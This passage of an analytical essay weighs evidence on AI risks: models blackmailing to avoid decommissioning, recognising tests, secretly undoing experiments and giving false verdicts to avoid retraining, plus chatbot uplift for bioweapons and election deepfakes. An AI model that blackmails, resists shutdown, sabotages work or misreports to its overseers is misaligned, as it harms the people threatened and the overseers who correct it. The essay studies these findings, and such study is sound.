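| They do it in ordinary use | None; Anthropic saw no such tendency in ordinary contexts | The artificial setting |
| They have a lasting goal of their own | None; Anthropic looked for coherent hidden goals and found none | Role-play, and the vocabulary of human motives |

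Anyone who took 84% or 96% as a forecast of how often deployed models would resort to blackmail should lower that forecast sharply. But the criticism doesn't show that deployed models behave well. The models are still capable of blackmail, and for some purposes that is enough to justify precautions. A company deciding whether to let an agent send email without approval needs to know what the agent might do in a bad situation, even if nobody can say how often such situations arise.

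Summerfield and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a capability alone is a lesser danger, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is right about the risk of a model rebelling against its operators, but it is less reassuring about the risk of operators using a model to blackmail someone.

### The plot of a familiar story

People often dismiss results like these by saying that a language model only repeats what it has read. Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, makes this argument about the Bing chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Edesess writes that the chatbot had learned from romance novels and produced the words most likely to follow the reporter's questions. In his view, it did exactly what its designers had built it to do, so people who infer an existential risk from such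 episodes have misunderstood the technology. He does not discuss the blackmail tests, but the argument applies equally well to them.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since reached a similar view in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the blackmail came largely from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without tool use, and it did not carry over well when testers made the model an agent with an email account. The model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way its original training text suggested an AI would.

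They have some evidence for this. In a related test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that it was moving away from the character Anthropic had trained, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

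In a stronger statement on X, quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company said it believed the original cause was internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The experiments show that good stories reduce the behaviour. One would expect that if bad stories had caused it, but it does not quite establish that they did, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

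But if Anthropic is right, Edesess is right about the mechanism and wrong about what follows from it. He treats producing likely text as the designers' only goal, but Anthropic also wanted an assistant that does not threaten people, and it changed its training because it did not have one. An agent that sends a threatening email because stories go that way has still threatened someone. The explanation is also a reason to worry about some real deployments, because offices have affairs, rivalries and decisions to replace software.

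The role-play explanation counts heavily against the claim of a lasting goal. The models' written reasoning also counts against it. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model starts from an assigned goal of serving American interests, reasons that it could not serve them once decommissioned, and decides to use the affair as leverage. It treated staying switched on as a means to a goal that someone else had given it. That fits the intermediate-goal step in the argument for loss of control, which never required the model to have a secret ambition. But researchers disagree about how far such written reasoning reflects the process that produces a model's behaviour, so the example is suggestive at best.

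### How much a perfect score proves

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the test, meaning that none of them blackmail anyone. heise reported that the problem is now considered solved. Anthropic was more cautious, saying that its audits cannot yet rule out that a model would choose catastrophic action on its own in some situation. The press had left the caveats out of its coverage of the alarming result in 2025, and this caveat was also easy to leave out a year later.

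A perfect score could mean that the models behave better, that they have learned to pass this particular kind of test, or that they recognise when they are being tested. The training experiments provide evidence about the second possibility. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also contained reasoning about values and ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of these transcripts.

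They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations resemble the tests much less, but they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Since advising a person on a hard choice does not teach a model what to do with an engineer's emails, this is good evidence that at least some of the improvement is genuine.

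Anthropic trained two of the released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built like the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Haiku 4.5 was the first in a run of models with perfect scores, but its score deserves less weight than those of its successors because of this training.

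It is harder to rule out that the model recognized the test. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal activity into readable text. When its researchers applied them to runs in which Claude declined to blackmail, the translations included remarks such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", even where Claude had voiced no suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs of test recognition in 26% of cases on a standard set of coding problems, compared with under 1% in conversations with real users. The article warns that the method has structural problems, and a fluent translation does not prove what the model was computing, but a gap that large probably reflects something real.

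How strongly a pass suggests that a model is harmless depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave itself. If a harmless model always passes, and a model that would blackmail someone in real use has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of recognising the test and behaving itself, a pass is only 1.1 times as probable from the harmless model and hardly changes the odds. If the dangerous model's chance were 10%, a pass would be ten times as probable from the harmless one. Nobody yet has a trustworthy figure for the real chance.

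Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour either. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave because the story seems to call for it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in new simulated workplaces. In about half its runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undid an experiment it objected to. It was also the model that most often said it might be in a test. Whether it said so in a given run made little difference to its behaviour, though twenty runs are too few to be sure.

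The new scenarios also show that a perfect blackmail score guarantees little. In one, the researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions, and said that a verdict of disobedience would help train such behaviour away. Claude models that disapproved of the instructions often gave a verdict they had acknowledged was literally false. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave the false verdict, but hardly ever did so when the researchers kept the transcript the same and reversed the stated consequence. That comparison is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and it supports a claim about tendency much better than the blackmail test did. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they went looking for failures, adjusted scenarios against particular models, and chose transcripts about issues on which Claude models were likely to object, so their rates do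 not rank developers or predict behaviour in use.

There is no measured rate of such conduct in ordinary use, only reports of individual incidents. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. This uncomfortably resembles blackmail, and no laboratory had built the situation or removed the alternatives. But a single case cannot show how common such conduct is, and, as on Moltbook, an owner may have prompted the agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went beyond their instructions, but they were trying to get past a scorer. Neither incident involved an AI trying to avoid its own replacement, which was the part of the 2025 story that had made the headlines.

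## Chatbots and biological weapons: what a trial that finds no effect rules out

Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on scheming for lacking control conditions. The best-known early evidence that chatbots could help people make biological weapons had the same weakness, but researchers in that field later ran controlled studies and eventually a randomized trial in a working laboratory, which found no significant effect. Unlike the withdrawal of the drone story, a negative test result is a reason for calm. How strong a reason depends on how small an effect the test would have detected.

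The specific claim was that chatbots give untrained people access to viruses that could cause a pandemic. The wider risk is that AI makes a catastrophic biological attack more likely.

### An hour in a classroom

For a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific background investigated whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). Three groups of three or four people questioned GPT-4 and other chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses with pandemic potential, outlined how laboratories produce them, pointed to published protocols and suggested how people without laboratory skills might get this done. They refused only occasionally. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely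 accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

In the same paper, Soice and colleagues cautioned that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate one. Smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they considered it out of reach for non-scientists, and they thought the more accessible viruses would probably not cause one even if released on purpose. They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and it involved no laboratory work.

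Headlines at the time were less careful. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected several in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including Vox's warning that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". They thought such headlines would lead readers to believe that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

### The missing comparison

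In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about open-source AI models. Many led back to the MIT exercise. 1a3orn argued that such evidence must show both that the model provides information people cannot easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. For example, public explanations of how an atomic bomb works are not enough to build one, because very few people can get refined uranium.

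The MIT exercise had no group that used only a search engine, so it could not test the first condition. The students could even run web searches on their own devices while they questioned the chatbots. They would probably have come back with alarming answers whether or not the chatbots added anything, so the likelihood ratio of those answers is close to 1. In an essay, 1a3orn similarly observed that no result of the exercise could have shown the models to be harmless, and also suspected the funder behind much of this research of paying for the conclusions it wanted. That suspicion is harder to establish and matters less, because the missing comparison is a flaw regardless of who funded the exercise.

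This criticism weakens the exercise as evidence but doesn't show that chatbots are useless to an attacker. The people who replied under *Propaganda or Science* mostly accepted it as a criticism of claims about the chatbots of 2023. A researcher behind a follow-up study agreed that a search-engine control would have made that study more rigorous. But several objected that the serious worry had always been about future models. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models, but added that the policy paper discussed distant models when describing the danger and the near future when recommending rules. A warning about later models could be right even if present ones are harmless, but an experiment on present models does little to support it.

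### Two studies of plans and answers

In January 2024 two organisations published studies that included the missing control. Both measured *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with access to an AI system than with only the tools they already have.

The first trial came from RAND, an American think tank. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited teams to play attackers and plan a biological attack, and reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts 15 teams of three, working on four scenarios. All the teams had internet access, and in each scenario two of them also had a chatbot, a different one for each team. Experts then scored the plans. According to the training company AI CERTs, plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average on a nine-point scale,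 a difference that chance could easily explain. A team that specialised in getting round the chatbots' safeguards scored highest.

With so few teams, differences in individual skill could easily hide a real effect. Yet RAND announced, as Walsh reports, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state actors. That claim overstated the evidence, as the classroom paper had, and made the risk seem smaller than the trial could show. Mouton was more careful. DailyAI quoted him as saying that the failure of current models did not rule out success by later ones.

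The second study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, and gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came with AI help. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

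OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced them. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some large differences by luck, so they usually demand stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI did this, but noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It also argued that such rules exist to prevent false positives, whereas in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm.

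OpenAI's study therefore gave weak evidence of a small effect. It also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than the researchers had expected. Bioterrorism was rare despite this, which suggested that something other than a lack of information was holding people back. The study tested written answers, so it could not show whether AI helps people overcome that other obstacle.

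### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, each had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus, using harmless materials. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and trained them only in safety and in using language models.

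An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, in advance, so they could not pick a flattering one afterwards.

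Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results looked better for AI. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at least a little at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one they had planned, but it uses far more of the data.

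Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI lost some confidence in it, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### How small an effect could the trial have missed?

A study's *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is there. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have meant about 14 finishers in one group and 31 in the other. They got nine in total. If AI had doubled the success rate from such a low base, the AI group would have had about ten finishers and the internet group five, and luck produces gaps of that size quite often. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds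 of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (At success rates this low, doubling the odds is nearly the same as doubling the rate.)

If AI made no difference, the trial would have had at least a 95% chance of a non-significant result. If AI doubled the odds, that chance would have been 64%. A non-significant result is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. With a likelihood ratio that small, reporting only that "a trial found no effect" gives very little reason to reject a doubling.

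The estimate of 1.4 and its 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, can also be used to compare how well different amounts of uplift fit the result. Because the estimate is a ratio, the comparison uses logarithms, which put a halving and a doubling equally far from no change. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, which are 1.26 apart. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on this scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 0.32. The centre is about 0.34, the logarithm of 1.4. No uplift (a logarithm of 0) is therefore a little over one standard deviation below the centre, a doubling (0.69) is about as far above it, and a tripling (1.10) is about 2.35 standard deviations above it. The height of the normal curve z standard deviations from the centre is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and the ratio of the heights at two amounts of uplift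 is their likelihood ratio.

| Suppose AI really multiplied success by | How well this fits the result, compared with no uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | about 1.7 times as well |
| 2 | about equally well |
| 2.5 | about a third as well |
| 3 | about a ninth as well |

A reader who thought "no uplift" and "a doubling" equally likely before the trial should still think them about equally likely. A reader who thought no uplift and a tripling equally likely should now give the tripling a probability of 10%.

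This calculation is rough. It treats the interval as if it came only from the data, but the statistical model also used mild starting assumptions. The interval applies to a hypothetical further task of the same kind, so it includes differences between tasks as well as chance in who finished. The calculation also compares exact values, though nobody expects an uplift of exactly 2. A simpler check, using only the nine people who completed the core tasks, comes out at about 2.5 to 1 against a doubling, which is still weak evidence.

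The trial does show decisively that a chatbot of mid-2025 does not make this work easy for a typical beginner. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 would have been roughly one in a million. The result is therefore a rebutting defeater, in Pollock's sense, for the claim that the chatbot makes the work easy. But the forecasters also overestimated the internet group, predicting 12%, so part of their mistake was about how hard the tasks are for anyone. The trial does little more than rule out the larger estimates of how much AI adds to a small chance of success.

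### Other models, other users

The trial also tested only the models available at the time. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or what models could do with specialised tools built around them.

Some of the failures in the trial were due to the models' mistakes. One core task required participants to specify exactly the right components, and the models often specified wrong ones. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. A more accurate model might remove that obstacle, but it could do less about poor manual skills. Measuring any such improvement would require a new trial.

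More practised users might have got more out of the same models. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that asking more questions would not have been enough.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they split the process into separate tasks, so no participant had to carry it out from start to finish. Neither group's success rate is therefore an estimate of how many people could make a dangerous virus.

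### The developers' own verdicts

While the trial was running, the companies that made the models were raising their estimates of the danger. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach "High" biological risk under its safety framework, and that it was mainly concerned about people with little scientific training. In July, as a precaution, OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI explained in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

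A precautionary rating is a decision about safeguards, and it can be right even if the model turns out to be harmless. If a company gives the rating whenever it cannot rule out a capability, some of the models it rates will lack that capability. The July rating therefore shows that OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability from its tests, which is real but limited evidence that the model had it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that in December OpenAI still described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as only "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. The trial does not contradict OpenAI's decision, since it could not exclude a doubling and did not list ChatGPT agent among its models.

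In 2023 Anthropic said that its models could probably give an attacker only a little help, but that this help might become serious within two to three years. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. CB-1 is the threshold closest to the 2023 claim. Anthropic reached this judgement at about the time it had forecast, but it made both the forecast and the judgement itself.

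Outsiders have checked parts of such judgements. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, wrote a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic used another SecureBio test on Claude Opus 4.6. However, these tests measure what a model can answer or design, and Hong and colleagues found that strong results on such tests can overstate what a beginner gains in the laboratory. Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.6 that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into the real world. As of early October 2026 there is no public laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model, so the finding about CB-1 rests largely on the company's own interpretation of its evidence.

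Some of that evidence may have to stay secret. A SecureBio employee told 1a3orn that researchers in this field base some of their views on examples they think are too dangerous to publish, but admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret information must be above reproach in everything they do make public. The trial comes closer to that standard than the developers' verdicts do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The registered plan and blind assessment also left little room for anyone's preferences to affect the main result.

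### Barriers besides information

Sceptics also make arguments that don't depend on the trial. One is that lab work requires *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can explain a procedure without giving anyone the skill to carry it out. Another is that many people already have the knowledge, and almost none of them use it to kill. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

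This is good evidence that knowledge alone is not enough, but it is less clear which barrier matters most. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has been stopping people. Low motivation among trained biologists is also weak evidence about people who have the motive but lack the training.

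Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. This case was picked because he succeeded, so it cannot show how often such people fail, and it involved explosives rather than viruses. The trial supports their view somewhat better, because more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, the task that people expected to depend on hands-on skill.

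The value of any uplift also depends on the rest of the pathway. In simplified form,

chance that an attempt succeeds = chance of getting the materials × chance of doing the laboratory work × chance of using the result effectively

If AI doubles the middle term and leaves the others unchanged, the overall risk doubles. A risk of one in a million would become two in a million, so strict control of materials keeps the absolute risk small even if AI improves. 1a3orn's condition about real obstacles applies most strongly to steps where people already succeed nearly every time, because AI has little to add there. More than nine in ten beginners failed the laboratory work in the trial, so it was not such a step. AI might also change the other terms, which the trial left out. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than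 the laboratory side.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about novices. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it provides no evidence about trained people. OpenAI's 2024 study did include experts, and they gained more from GPT-4 than the students did. But OpenAI gave the experts a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had to work around the ordinary version's refusals, so the comparison does not show which group benefits more.

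## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections: a correction that did weaken the risk

The laboratory trial of chatbots was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 2024 elections tested a different fear about AI on a far larger scale, though without a control group. The specific claim was that *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI) would deceive enough voters that year to change results. The wider risk is that someone uses AI to manipulate a democratic vote.

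In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information as the most severe global risk over the next two years. IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks* reports that the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, who put extreme weather second. Almost three billion people were due to vote in that period. The World Economic Forum attributed much of the concern to the possibility that malicious users of AI would flood the world with false narratives. Some headlines went further, and one used the phrase "tech-enabled Armageddon".

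A severity ranking doesn't predict that a particular election will go to the wrong candidate, so no single result could prove it false. But if cheap deepfakes could easily change election results, we should have seen some clear examples in a period when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote.

### Two famous fakes

Two incidents made the fear look reasonable. In the first, a fake recording spread online days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. The leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. His party came second, but that is weak evidence that the recording made it lose, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without it.

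In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message, and it would have worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the call $6 million, far more than he had saved by using AI.

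### Counting the fakes of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the forecast against what happened in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed all 78 uses of AI to make political content that the magazine WIRED had collected from the 2024 elections worldwide. For each case, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what the same deception would have cost without AI.

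Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In 19 of these, candidates or their supporters were apparently trying to improve their campaign material. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his voice to read out what he typed. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that actors, voice impersonators or photo editors could have made an equivalent of any of the deceptive ones for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

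People who wanted to deceive voters mostly used older methods. The News Literacy Project, which documented false stories about the US election, found seven times as many *cheap fakes* as AI-generated fakes. Cheap fakes are made by ordinary editing or by reusing real footage misleadingly. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign, about people eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes.

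These counts omit fakes that nobody caught, and the most convincing fakes would be the hardest to catch. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have gaps, although a separate German Marshall Fund list, which began earlier, had only 133 entries. But a fake has to reach a great many people to swing a national election, and one seen that widely is unlikely to escape every fact-checker and rival campaign.

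### Why cheaper fakes did not deceive more people

The explanation came before the elections. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand limits how much false information people consume, and supply hardly does. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, later broke the feared pathway into its premises. AI has to increase the production of false content, that content has to reach people and hold their attention, and it then has to change what they think or do. They grant that AI makes false content easier to produce, and they see attention as the main bottleneck. In simplified form,

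people deceived = false items made × people who see each item × share of them whom it misleads

Suppose AI multiplies the number of false items by ten. If the old and new items share the same limited attention, each item reaches a tenth as many people on average, and the number of people deceived stays the same.

False political stories mostly reach a small group of people who look for them. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and the internet already offered them more of these stories than they could read. A deepfake that confirms what they already believe is unlikely to change their votes. Better fakes also add little because crude editing is good enough for this audience. Simon and Altay note that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary account, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

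Even messages that reach other voters rarely influence them much. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choices in US general elections. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Most of this evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive news media. Simon, Altay and Mercier could not rule out larger effects elsewhere, and a fake may have more influence where voters have few other sources. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument about demand applies best to close, polarised races where both sides can already reach their supporters.

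### Why belief should fall for later elections too

While the withdrawal of the drone story removed only a piece of evidence, the critics of the deepfake forecast disputed a step in the pathway itself, from cheaper fakes to more deceived voters. Without that step, a better image generator is no reason to expect a stolen election. Their argument is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, and anyone who expected stolen elections because fakes had become cheaper should now expect them less. The argument also deserves more credit than an explanation made up afterwards, because the critics published it before the 2024 elections.

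The argument also applies to later elections. A new image model does not give voters more time or make them trust strangers. Someone who lowers her estimate of what deepfakes did in 2024 should also lower her estimate for 2028, unless she has reason to expect demand or distribution to change. In October 2026, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* recalled that 2024 was supposed to have been the first "AI election". It carried a similar warning about the coming midterms, though better tools alone would not have justified one.

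Her estimate should not fall to zero, because a fake that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race without anyone being able to show that it had. The 2024 elections are evidence only against the prediction of large and obvious effects.

Legal and reputational risks may instead explain why deceptive fakes were scarce in 2024. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), political consultants and influencers make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden or hostile uses carry these risks. If these risks did keep fakes scarce, 2024 was a weaker test of what abundant fakes would do, and laxer enforcement could make later elections worse. But the same study found that social context limits how far content resonates or spreads, which is close to what Simon and his colleagues say about demand.

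### A much larger supply in 2026

The supply of AI-generated political ads increased hugely for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300. Campaigns and their supporters spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), but the Democrats won by a landslide. James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, won his race after one of the ads showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

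This is weaker evidence than it looks. Many polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and the ads may have narrowed it. Strategists and analysts concluded that the ads did not sway voters, but nobody compared similar voters who did and did not see them. Many of the ads were also too absurd to be mistaken for real footage, so they were a poor test of whether voters fall for convincing fakes. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 nobody will be able to tell fakes from real footage. He may be right, but the sceptics' argument did not rest mainly on the poor quality of the fakes.

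The foreign campaigns are better evidence for that argument, because they had the predicted trouble reaching people. CNA describes three groups of accounts linked to China that drew attention mostly from their own circles. A Russian operation aimed at voters in three countries published more than 150,000 posts from over 50 fake accounts and used more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Experts told CNA that such operations had struggled to find an audience, though some of the interference in 2024 may not have come to light yet.

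An Iranian operation got further. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them. This gets around the bottleneck because readers already trust a real publication, and Simon and Altay thought AI could hardly provide that trust. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms, so the case is little evidence of an effect on votes. But it shows how fakes can get past the editors people rely on, and that change would justify raising the estimate of the risk again.

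### Persuasion by conversation

Unlike a deepfake or an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

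Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made the model less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with others.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled people, again in text conversations with British participants. Elite debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Co-author Christopher Summerfield also led the critique of research on scheming, so the team included someone who does not accept every alarming result about AI.

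| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | How much further AI shifted opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI also did better when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

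Some of this is awkward for the sceptics. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it extremely hard to convince people of false information that they disagree with, but 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. The issues were policy opinions rather than factual falsehoods, so both can be true. But inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. That weakens Simon and Altay's cautious hope that chatbots would persuade best when the evidence supported them.

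However, most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. In a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

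average shift among all adults = share who have the conversation × shift per conversation

If 8% of adults shifted by the immediate effect of 12.9 points, the average shift across all adults would be about 1 point. With the lasting effect of 1.9 points, it would be about 0.15. Both are high estimates, because they assume that all of those people had a persuasive conversation and that all the chatbots pushed the same way. Research that Bode and Groome describe found that people ask chatbots for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on how to vote. The points also measure opinions about policies, which are easier to change than votes.

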